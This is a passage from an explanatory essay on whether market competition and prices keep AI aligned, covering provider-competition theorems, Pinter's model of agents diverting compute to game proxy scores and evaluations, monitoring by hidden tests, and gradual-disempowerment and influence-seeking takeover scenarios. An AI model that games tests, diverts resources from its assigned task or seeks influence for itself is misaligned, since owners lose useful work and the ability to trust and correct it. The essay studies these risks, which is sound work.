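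- The user consults every provider, and a perfectly aligned model could lead her to exactly the right action. In every equilibrium, she then does at most 2ε worse than she would with that aligned model.
- A perfectly aligned model could tell her only roughly what each action is worth. She still does almost as well, but she has to report her beliefs honestly during the conversation and leave some chance of picking an action that looks slightly worse.
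- The user tries out all the providers and then signs up with the best one. She does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model, however much or little that model could teach her.

Choosing partly at random can help because a user who always picks the best-looking action might switch from A to B over a tiny difference in what two providers told her. If she instead picks A 88% of the time when it looks better by 0.1, small differences in the advice change her behaviour only slightly. It then hardly matters which provider informed her, and the argument about averages holds. At that level of randomness, she loses about 0.012 on average in the drug example.

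The theorem about rough estimates is the furthest from practice. It also assumes that the user's information and the provider's overlap, so that having one makes the other less valuable. Even then, for a choice between two drugs, the proof allows up to 120 trillion rounds of conversation before the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

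The theorem about signing up with one provider more closely matches how a hospital buys software. If the hospital's current model served it badly, a rival could win the contract by offering what a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and the condition ensures that some provider would want to make that offer. But this works only if the hospital can tell which model is best for it. If it can't, the market has the hidden-quality problem Akerlof described for used cars. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that users draw the right conclusions from what they learn and use every model optimally. They call for protocols that don't depend on such implausible behaviour.

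### A bias that every provider shares

We can add a third drug, C, which is worth only 0.2 to the patient. Both providers rate it 0.9 because both sponsors make a large profit on it. Provider 1 rates C above A by 0.5 and provider 2 by 0.1, so every weighted average of their ratings also puts C first. Adding the constant c can't correct this, because it changes all three ratings by the same amount.

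The smallest possible error is 0.35. The theorem's lower bound on the patient's outcome is then 0.6 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.1, which is uninformative because the worst possible outcome is 0. If the doctor already believes that C is the best drug, neither provider gains by correcting her.

Competition can cancel biases that oppose one another, but it can't be relied on to cancel a bias that the market gives to every provider. This follows from the condition, although Collina and colleagues don't put it in these terms. The café owner's assistant may have such a bias, since praise earned more than a warning under every way of charging in the invented figures. If every provider's assistant has it, she could ask five assistants and hear the same praise from each.

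A provider with a different motive can help even if it is also biased. Suppose an insurer that has to pay for drug C runs a third model. The insurer rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, as the patient would, but rates C at 0. Weighting each of the two sponsored providers at 1/9 and the insurer at 7/9 gives averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which match what the drugs are worth to the patient. The insurer gains when the doctor switches from C to A, so it has a reason to tell her that A is better. Another provider with the same sponsors as the first two would add nothing. This is a reason to have some models from public institutions or non-profits, such as Apertus, even if they are no better than commercial models on average.

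Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to serve the user's interests but err at random. These errors tend to cancel out, but this can take many models. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 independently trained models are enough, by the paper's formula, to be 95% sure that ε is no more than 0.1. The formula is conservative, so fewer would often be enough. But only a handful of companies train leading models, and they use much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

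### Tests on ethics, films and opinions

To see whether a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model does, Collina and colleagues used three sets of data:

- ETHICS is a collection of moral scenarios. A language model, told to judge by gut feeling like an ordinary person, scored 1,000 of them and stood in for the user. The same model, following 100 reworded versions of the instructions, stood in for the providers.
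- MovieLens contains people's film ratings. The average human rating of each film stood in for the user's preferences, and a language model with 100 differently worded instructions again played the providers.
- OpinionQA contains answers to American opinion surveys. Here the users were real respondents and the providers were nine language models.

With all 100 versions available, the best mixture had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single version on ETHICS and up to 75% lower on MovieLens. The typical error was therefore about 31% smaller on ETHICS and up to 50% smaller on MovieLens. On OpinionQA, the best mixture also came closer to people's answers than the best single model. A plain average did much less well, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single version. A user who averaged the models' advice could therefore do worse than one who found a good model and stayed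 with it.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence on whether the condition holds in a market. The theorems need the mixture to be close to the user's preferences for every action and state, but the tests measured the average error, which can be small even if one dangerous action gets a very wrong rating. Rewording an instruction also produces scattered errors, which don't reproduce what happens when several companies profit from the same bad advice. Collina and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the first two tests with more distinct characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, but none of those characters had a commercial incentive.

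They also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and in most cases she gained a good deal when a second provider joined the first. The simulated providers and user followed the rules of the theory, so the results show that the guarantee is often pessimistic if people behave as assumed, but not whether people do behave that way.

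### Many users and personalised models

A real model serves millions of people who want different things. A later paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), finds that whether competition can serve all of them depends on whether a provider can treat users differently.

Suppose the café owner and a rival in the next town are each choosing a site for a new branch. There are so many sites that neither will open a branch without advice. Provider 1 gains 1 point if the café owner picks the right site and 2 points if her rival doesn't open a branch. Provider 2 gains 1 point if the rival picks the right site and 2 points if the café owner doesn't open a branch.

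If each provider has to offer the same model to both people, a helpful model informs them both. Provider 1 would then get 1 point, but it gets 2 if both stay ignorant. Provider 2 faces the same choice, so there is an equilibrium in which neither model gives useful information. If the providers can personalise their models, provider 1 gains by informing only the café owner, whatever provider 2 does, and provider 2 gains by informing only her rival. Competition then puts the providers in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 1 point instead of 2, and the users benefit because both learn what they need.

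The general theorem for personalised models has two conditions. Each provider's payoff must be roughly a sum of separate amounts, one per user, and for each user, a suitably weighted combination of the providers' amounts must come close to what that user wants. In every equilibrium, each user then does nearly as well as she would with her own aligned model. That aligned model has only the information that all the relevant providers share, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a provider will reveal something only it knows.

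A single model for everybody can also work, but under a stricter condition. Each relevant provider must want a weighted mixture of what its users want, and one model must be able to serve all the users best at once, for example by telling everyone everything it knows. In a test with demographic groups from OpinionQA, errors were roughly 40% larger under the stricter condition than under the looser one. When all users share a model, a new user with unusual preferences can break the guarantee for everybody else, which can't happen when each user has her own.

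This is a surprising point in favour of personalisation and against open-weight models, which give the same answers to anyone who downloads them. But it depends on users knowing how much each model helps them. An assistant that remembers months of conversation could also learn which flattery works on a particular user, who might then mistake a worse model for a better one. The looser condition also doesn't remove biases that all the providers share. If they all gain from flattering users, personalisation helps them do it more precisely.

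### AI agents that divert computing power

Prices could discipline AI even when nobody compares providers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents use some of their computing power for a task the owner never authorised. For instance, a coding agent might spend its time learning to pass evaluations instead of writing the software customers need. In Ely and Szentes's economy, selection changes the machines' aims, but Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed and examines how wages and prices affect their behaviour.

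The model works as follows:

1. A firm owns a certain amount of AI capacity. Its agent uses an amount a for useful work and diverts the rest, b.
2. The owner sees how much useful AI there is and hires workers to go with it.
3. A common loss may then destroy part of the whole economy's output. It becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more.

The agent values the firm's expected profit and also a proxy score, such as its test results, which rises with b but at a diminishing rate. It diverts capacity until the last unit is worth the same in both uses:

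m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The left side is what the agent gives up by diverting another unit, and the right side is what it gains in proxy score. Here m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after the common loss, ψ determines how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly the score stops improving.

Prices restrain the agents, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. If agents everywhere divert more, less AI is left for useful work, and firms want fewer workers at the old wage. The model fixes the number of workers, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Cheaper labour makes the AI still doing useful work more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less.

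In Pinter's illustration, a firm has one unit of capacity and the extra profit is 0.2 × a^−0.8. If agents diverted half their capacity, the extra profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, mostly because useful AI would be scarcer within each firm. With the wage held fixed, it would still rise to about 0.32, so the lower wage accounts for only about a fifth of the increase.

Prices have this effect only because profit is already one of the agent's goals. They would not influence an agent whose only goal was a high test score.

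### Two stable outcomes in the same economy

The common loss works against price discipline. It reduces the firm's income but not the agent's proxy score, because an agent gets credit for passing a test even if a disaster later wipes out the firm's income. When agents expect heavy diversion, they expect the firm to keep less of its profit, so useful work seems less worthwhile and they divert more.

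Pinter's illustration sets ψ at 0.023 and b₀ at 0.1. If there were no common risk, m would be 1, and the two sides of the equation would be equal, at about 0.202, when b is 0.014. The agent would divert only 1.4% of its capacity. Now suppose that a common loss would destroy 99% of output and that its probability is 1 − e^(−5b). Then m equals 0.01 + 0.99e^(−5b), and the equation becomes

(0.01 + 0.99e^(−5b)) × 0.2 × (1 − b)^−0.8 = 0.023 / (0.1 + b)

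At b = 0.03, the left side (0.86 × 0.205) and the right side (0.023 / 0.13) both equal about 0.177. The equation has two other solutions.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit the firm expects to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
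| Value of one more unit in either use | 0.177 | 0.051 | 0.024 |

The same agents with the same aims could therefore divert either 3% or 87% of their capacity, depending on what they expect one another to do. The middle solution is unstable because a small error in expectations would grow and push the economy towards one of the others. The bad outcome would disappear if agents cared less about the proxy score, and would be the only one left if they cared more.

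The feedback also disappears if the common loss reduces the proxy score by the same proportion as it reduces profit. An owner might arrange this by crediting the agent for a test only after the software has worked for a year, though the agent would then have to care about credit that far in the future.

Competition among many small agents adds to the danger, because each of them ignores its own effect on the common risk. Pinter also considers a single AI controller that directs the agents of many firms. This controller has one new reason to divert capacity, because using less AI lowers the wages its firms pay. If there were no common risk, a controller of half the economy would value useful work 20% less than a small agent does and would divert more. But the controller also takes into account that diversion endangers all its firms at once. With the numbers above, it would value useful work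 about eight times as highly as a small agent does and would have no reason to start diverting. This result resembles the race models in which fewer developers take more care, and it has the same drawback that everybody depends on whoever is in control.

### Too much AI or too little

Pinter finds that owners can install too much AI capacity. Each firm treats wages and the common risk as fixed when it expands, but when all firms expand, they bid up wages. Higher wages make useful work less profitable and lead agents to divert more. More diversion makes the common loss more likely, which encourages further diversion. In one illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. The last bit of capacity costs 0.200 but is worth 0.141 to society.

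With two industries, firms can also install too little AI. Suppose a final product needs both devices and software. The agents that make devices divert almost nothing, while those that write software divert 61% of their capacity. If device makers install more AI, software becomes scarce relative to devices and its price rises. Software agents then find useful work more rewarding and return some of their capacity to it. In Pinter's example, this outweighs the extra diversion by device agents, so total diversion falls. Taxing AI capacity in the software industry would make people better off, but taxing it in the device industry would make them worse off.

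Pinter solved the example for 27 combinations of how heavily the two kinds of agent weight their proxy scores. Expanding AI in the device industry helped people in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. But the exception requires the two goods to be poor substitutes for each other. If buyers can easily switch from software to devices, the price of software rises too little to draw its agents back to work. A regulator would need to know such details about every industry to tell which ones to tax.

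Owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the proxy score less attractive to the agent. Pinter finds that, without a common risk, competing firms buy slightly too many of these checks. When every firm checks its agents more, useful output and wages both rise, and the higher wages reduce the profit that each owner expected from the checks. With a common risk, more checking also protects other firms, so firms may buy too many checks or too few. Starting from the owners' own choices and a stable outcome with some diversion, it reliably helps if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Useful output stays about the same at first, agents divert less, and the common loss becomes less likely.

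For AI safety policy, comparing capacity with verification may be more useful than asking whether firms verify enough. The comparison suggests asking companies to hold back some computing power and spend the money on checking what the rest is doing. But Pinter's owners can buy checks that work, whereas nobody yet knows how to check a very capable agent reliably.

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to estimate the main inputs for an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over a year. The central values in all twelve resulting sets of estimates led to a single equilibrium, in which agents diverted 1% to 6.6% of capacity and the probability of a common loss was 0.1% to 1.3%. The feedback from common risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

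These figures are opinions from AI models, the kind of system whose misalignment is in question. The low diversion is also mostly an input, since the AI models were asked how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Their pessimistic scenarios were far worse, and two gave a probability of loss of about 68% and 83%. Until someone measures how much capacity real agents divert, the economic model is more useful for showing how prices and risk interact than for predicting how much harm to expect.

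### Whether buyers switch to safer AI

Collina and colleagues assume that users move to whichever AI serves them best, and Pinter leaves the choice between providers to future research. Neither model is evidence that AI buyers actually switch for safety or reliability.

The experiments on flattery and on companion apps' farewells give mixed evidence on whether competition corrects misaligned AI. Flattery made people more willing to return, while clinging replies to a goodbye made them more inclined to quit. In both cases, people responded to how the conversation felt, which doesn't reveal whether an AI has safeguards that protect strangers.

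Experience with restaurants suggests that buyers respond to safety once they can see it. In 1998, Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene and that inspection scores rose. They also found a drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues attributed the drop to a large salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. It is therefore less clear whether the food became safer. A safety grade for AI models could likewise lead to higher scores without safer models if developers learned to do well on the inspection.

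A minority of careful customers can protect all the others. Suppose a provider makes 12 dollars a month from each customer and could make 13 by dropping a safeguard. If more than about 8% of its customers would notice and leave, it earns more by keeping the safeguard. The other customers benefit only if everyone gets the same model. A provider that personalises its models could keep the safeguard for customers who check and drop it for the rest. Personalisation, which in theory helps well-informed users, could therefore remove the protection they give less careful ones.

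## Whether human buyers still steer an economy in which AI does most of the work

Careful customers can push a company to behave well only while it needs their money. Most people earn that money by working, so they may lose influence if AI does most of the work. This would fall under Reading 3, which concerns the economy as a whole.

### Why markets respond to people at all

Markets respond to people because people work, buy things and own things. A café owner gets fresh milk because she pays for it and could switch suppliers. Her baristas affect how she runs the café because they can quit or refuse to serve spoiled milk. As the owner, she decides whether to spend the profits on a second branch.

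For most people, wages pay for most of what they buy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work, but AI might eventually do nearly all the mental work that people could move to.

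### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any AI system trying to take it from them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve people fairly well today. People steer them on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but it matters more that these systems can't run without human workers.
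2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs. A company that keeps its staff, or has a manager check every decision, loses business to one that doesn't. Employers must also follow labour laws and pay taxes on wages, while AI has few equivalent costs.
3. People and companies see this coming and invest less in human skills, which makes AI more attractive still.
4. Wages shrink, so workers have less to spend. AI systems also choose more of the suppliers, the investments and even the products that consumers buy.
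5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the rules that might have protected human workers.
6. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, but a state with automated forces needn't worry about that.

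Culture could change in a similar way. Very harmful ideas tended to ruin the communities that held them, which limited how far they spread. If AI systems produce and pass on most writing, music and news, such ideas could keep spreading however badly they affect people.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but most of the economy does things they didn't choose, such as building computers for calculations nobody understands. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

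Each step describes an incentive that exists in some form today. The conclusion is much less certain, because it requires every step to continue for years without anyone reversing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is open to doubt, since millions of people who had just lost their wages could still vote, and workers who still had jobs could strike.

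### Whether each system obeys its owner

Two earlier accounts also describe a gradual loss of control, but they differ on what the AI systems are doing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error can find a message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use it to find out whether electing her would help bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals such as profit to win out over what people really care about. People would correct each proxy as it failed, until the corrections became too complicated for them to judge.

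Christiano also fears that training will produce systems that seek influence for themselves. They would score well in training because good scores lead people to give them more influence. They might then stop cooperating during a war or a cyberattack, when people could no longer regain control.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a different scenario. Companies buy software that manages their staff more profitably than people do. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so others have to copy them. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mostly with each other, and together they can run without any other company. They sell people cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are harmful. Countries that regulate them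 strictly fall behind. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of this story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but competition leads to the same outcome. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

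In Christiano's account, the AI systems don't do what their owners really want, whereas in Critch's, each system serves its company's board well enough for the board to keep using it. The board would like to review the AI's decisions, but reviews slow the company down, so it tells the AI to go ahead without them, while wishing other boards would stop doing the same.

Christiano objected that shareholders need food and air too, so an AI manager that really worked for them would secure both, or at least explain the danger to the board. He would call the AI misaligned with the board members if it kept them happy from day to day while drifting away from what they wanted. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that each board would accept a little less of it to keep up with the others.

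Some of this disagreement is about a word, but Christiano's objection makes Critch's ending hard to believe. A few governments could stop the companies by force, and they would have strong reason to if honest AI advisers told them that everybody was about to die. A slow loss of influence is more plausible, because advisers may never have anything so alarming to report.

### Whose demand directs production

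Suppose labour's share of a country's income falls from 60% to 10%, and the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, land and data centres. Assume that the richest tenth of people own 70% of the capital and the poorest half own 2%, with 28% belonging to everyone in between. Assume also that the richest tenth receive 30% of all wages, the poorest half 20% and the people in between 50%. These splits are invented, and they stay the same throughout. If everybody spends their whole income and there are no taxes, spending divides as follows:

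| | Labour's share is 60% | Labour's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 46% | 66% |
| People in between | 41.2% | 30.2% |
| Poorest half | 12.8% | 3.8% |

The poorest half's total falls from 12.8 (20% of 60 plus 2% of 40) to 3.8 (20% of 10 plus 2% of 90). The richest tenth used to have 3.6 times as much money as the poorest half. Now they have 17 times as much, so companies have more reason to build the tutor for wealthy families.

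The poorest half can become richer in absolute terms even as their share of total income falls. If the country's total income grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, theirs rises from 12.8 to 38, and they can buy about three times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, such as entertainment, perhaps. But the supply of land is fixed. If land prices rise tenfold along with total income, the poorest half can buy only about 30% as much land as before, and could have much less room to live in.

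People still make all the purchases in this example, so the change moves power from poorer people to richer ones. People would lose power to machines only if they also lost control over how companies use their profits. Suppose companies pay out only 30 of the 90 units of capital income, and their AI managers reinvest the other 60 in power stations, chips and new companies. People then decide how to spend only 40% of the country's income. They still own the rest on paper, but they can direct it only if they can make the companies pay it out.

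### Whether owning the capital is enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the paper's economic argument "unconvincing as stated". It accepts that people will no longer earn wages, but argues that some will still own capital, which will bring them a large income that superhuman AI can invest for them. It does take seriously a version of the scenario in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, though it finds this version only possibly plausible.

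In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepted that shareholders often know little about what their companies do, but pointed out that the companies still make money for them. Shareholders could use that money to fund art or "fill the world with happy lizards" if they liked. On this view, power would be concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone.

A co-author of the paper replied that AI mostly works for companies, states and other organisations rather than for individuals, and that these organisations try to preserve themselves and serve people less well than they seem to. If AI obeys them, they may stay powerful for longer than people do. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the writer Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

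The aristocrats lost their power to other people, so their decline fits the critics' view at least as well. A landowner could also have bought railway shares, and savers today can spread their money over thousands of companies more easily than he could. But ownership depends on courts to enforce it and officials to carry out their rulings. As long as people do those jobs, or AI systems in those jobs follow the law, large shareholders can probably make a company pay out its profits. The poorest half would gain little from this, because they own only 2% of the capital in the example.

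### Work that people might keep

Another reply relies on comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can translate 100 pages or answer 20 phone calls, while a person can translate one page or answer two calls. Each call the AI answers takes time in which it could have translated five pages, while a person could have translated only half a page in the time a call takes them. If AI time is scarce, it makes sense to use the AI for translation and hire the person to answer the phones, even though the AI is better at both.

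That reasoning implies that the person will have some work, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If a company can run another copy of the AI for 50 cents an hour, each call costs it 2.5 cents, so it won't pay the person more than 5 cents an hour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that wages could fall below what people need to survive if AI labour grows faster than factories and other physical capital. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

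However, wages can rise even as their share of income falls. If total income grows tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, and the wage share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages rise from 60 units to 100. The average wage would then be two thirds higher than it is now, provided that people remained necessary for some valuable work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep setting goals for machines and taking responsibility for the results, and money to move towards things that are hard to measure, such as long-term research and goods that people value for their status. But it warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people benefit less and less from it, because too few of them check what AI produces. Buyers would have money to spend and still not get what they wanted, which is Akerlof's problem of hidden quality on a much larger scale. The paper proposes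 shared systems for verifying AI's work and rules that make somebody pay when it fails.

### What voters could do about it

In response to the worry that AI will disempower people, *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute income, especially to people who lose their jobs.

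In the example, a 21% tax on capital income, paid out equally to everyone, would be enough to bring the poorest half back to 12.8% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend taxing AI revenue, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. A country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits may fall behind others that don't. A government that pays most people's incomes also gains power over them just when it stops needing their taxes, so the problem moves from the economy to the state.

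Their evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on revenue from oil or something similar. Such governments can keep elites and the army loyal by sharing the money, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries give their citizens free schools and health care but don't let them vote their rulers out, so they illustrate relative rather than absolute disempowerment.

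Norway's experience supports the advice to act early. The country was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its experience can't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

### AI advisers for ordinary buyers

People could also use AI to defend their interests. An assistant can compare prices or read a contract before its user signs it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people faithfully and keep up with an automated economy.

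AI shopping assistants wouldn't do much to offset the loss of buying power. If an assistant got the poorest half 20% more for their money, it would be as if their share of spending had risen from 3.8% to about 4.6%, and that gain in share would disappear once richer people had equally good assistants. AI might help people more as shareholders. In the example, the bottom 90% of people hold 30% of the capital, enough to influence many companies if millions of small shareholders had AI delegates vote their shares together.

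The adviser also has to work for the person it advises, and the flight-booking assistants that recommended sponsored tickets did not always do so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that deferring to one can be harmless, but becomes harmful if, for example, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own. A shopper who lets an assistant pick her electricity supplier may lose nothing. But if the assistant also shapes what she wants, she may not be steering the economy even if she still makes every purchase.

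### Selfish ends or mere accumulation

If people keep control, the result depends on what they want. One argument is that economic forces will direct AI towards selfish ends. AI that obeys people makes them richer, and people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. In the US in 2019, gifts and charity made up only about 3% of a typical household's spending. Most people also keep eating meat even if they dislike the suffering it causes. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, people might accept that too.

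The opposing view is that competition selects for people and organisations that are good at accumulating resources, but doesn't determine how they later use those resources. A miser and a future philanthropist may both save all they can and end up equally rich. Very rich people may also run out of things to buy for themselves, while someone who wants to reduce suffering can spend any amount of money on it.

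The spending figures describe what people want now and don't show that competition favours selfish people. But people today are many times richer than their ancestors and don't clearly give away a larger share, so there is little sign yet that wealth satisfies selfish wants. Even if that share stayed at 3%, people who were a hundred times richer would give a hundred times as much.

Critch is more pessimistic about accumulation. He thinks that organisations that aim only to acquire more will tend to beat those that also care about other things, such as parents' relationships with their children. Christiano replied that this advantage takes effect very slowly. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year on their wealth, and most owners reinvest 99% of those earnings while one family reinvests 95% and spends the rest on what it cares about. After about 98 years, the other owners' wealth has grown 10,000-fold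 and the family's about 7,000-fold, so the family's share of the total has fallen by 30%.

The family would do much worse if its values also kept it out of the most profitable investments. With a return of 8% instead of 10%, its wealth would grow only about 1,300-fold over the same period, and its share would fall by 87%. Owners can therefore afford to spend some of their profits on other people, but their share shrinks quickly if they refuse to make money in ways that harm others.
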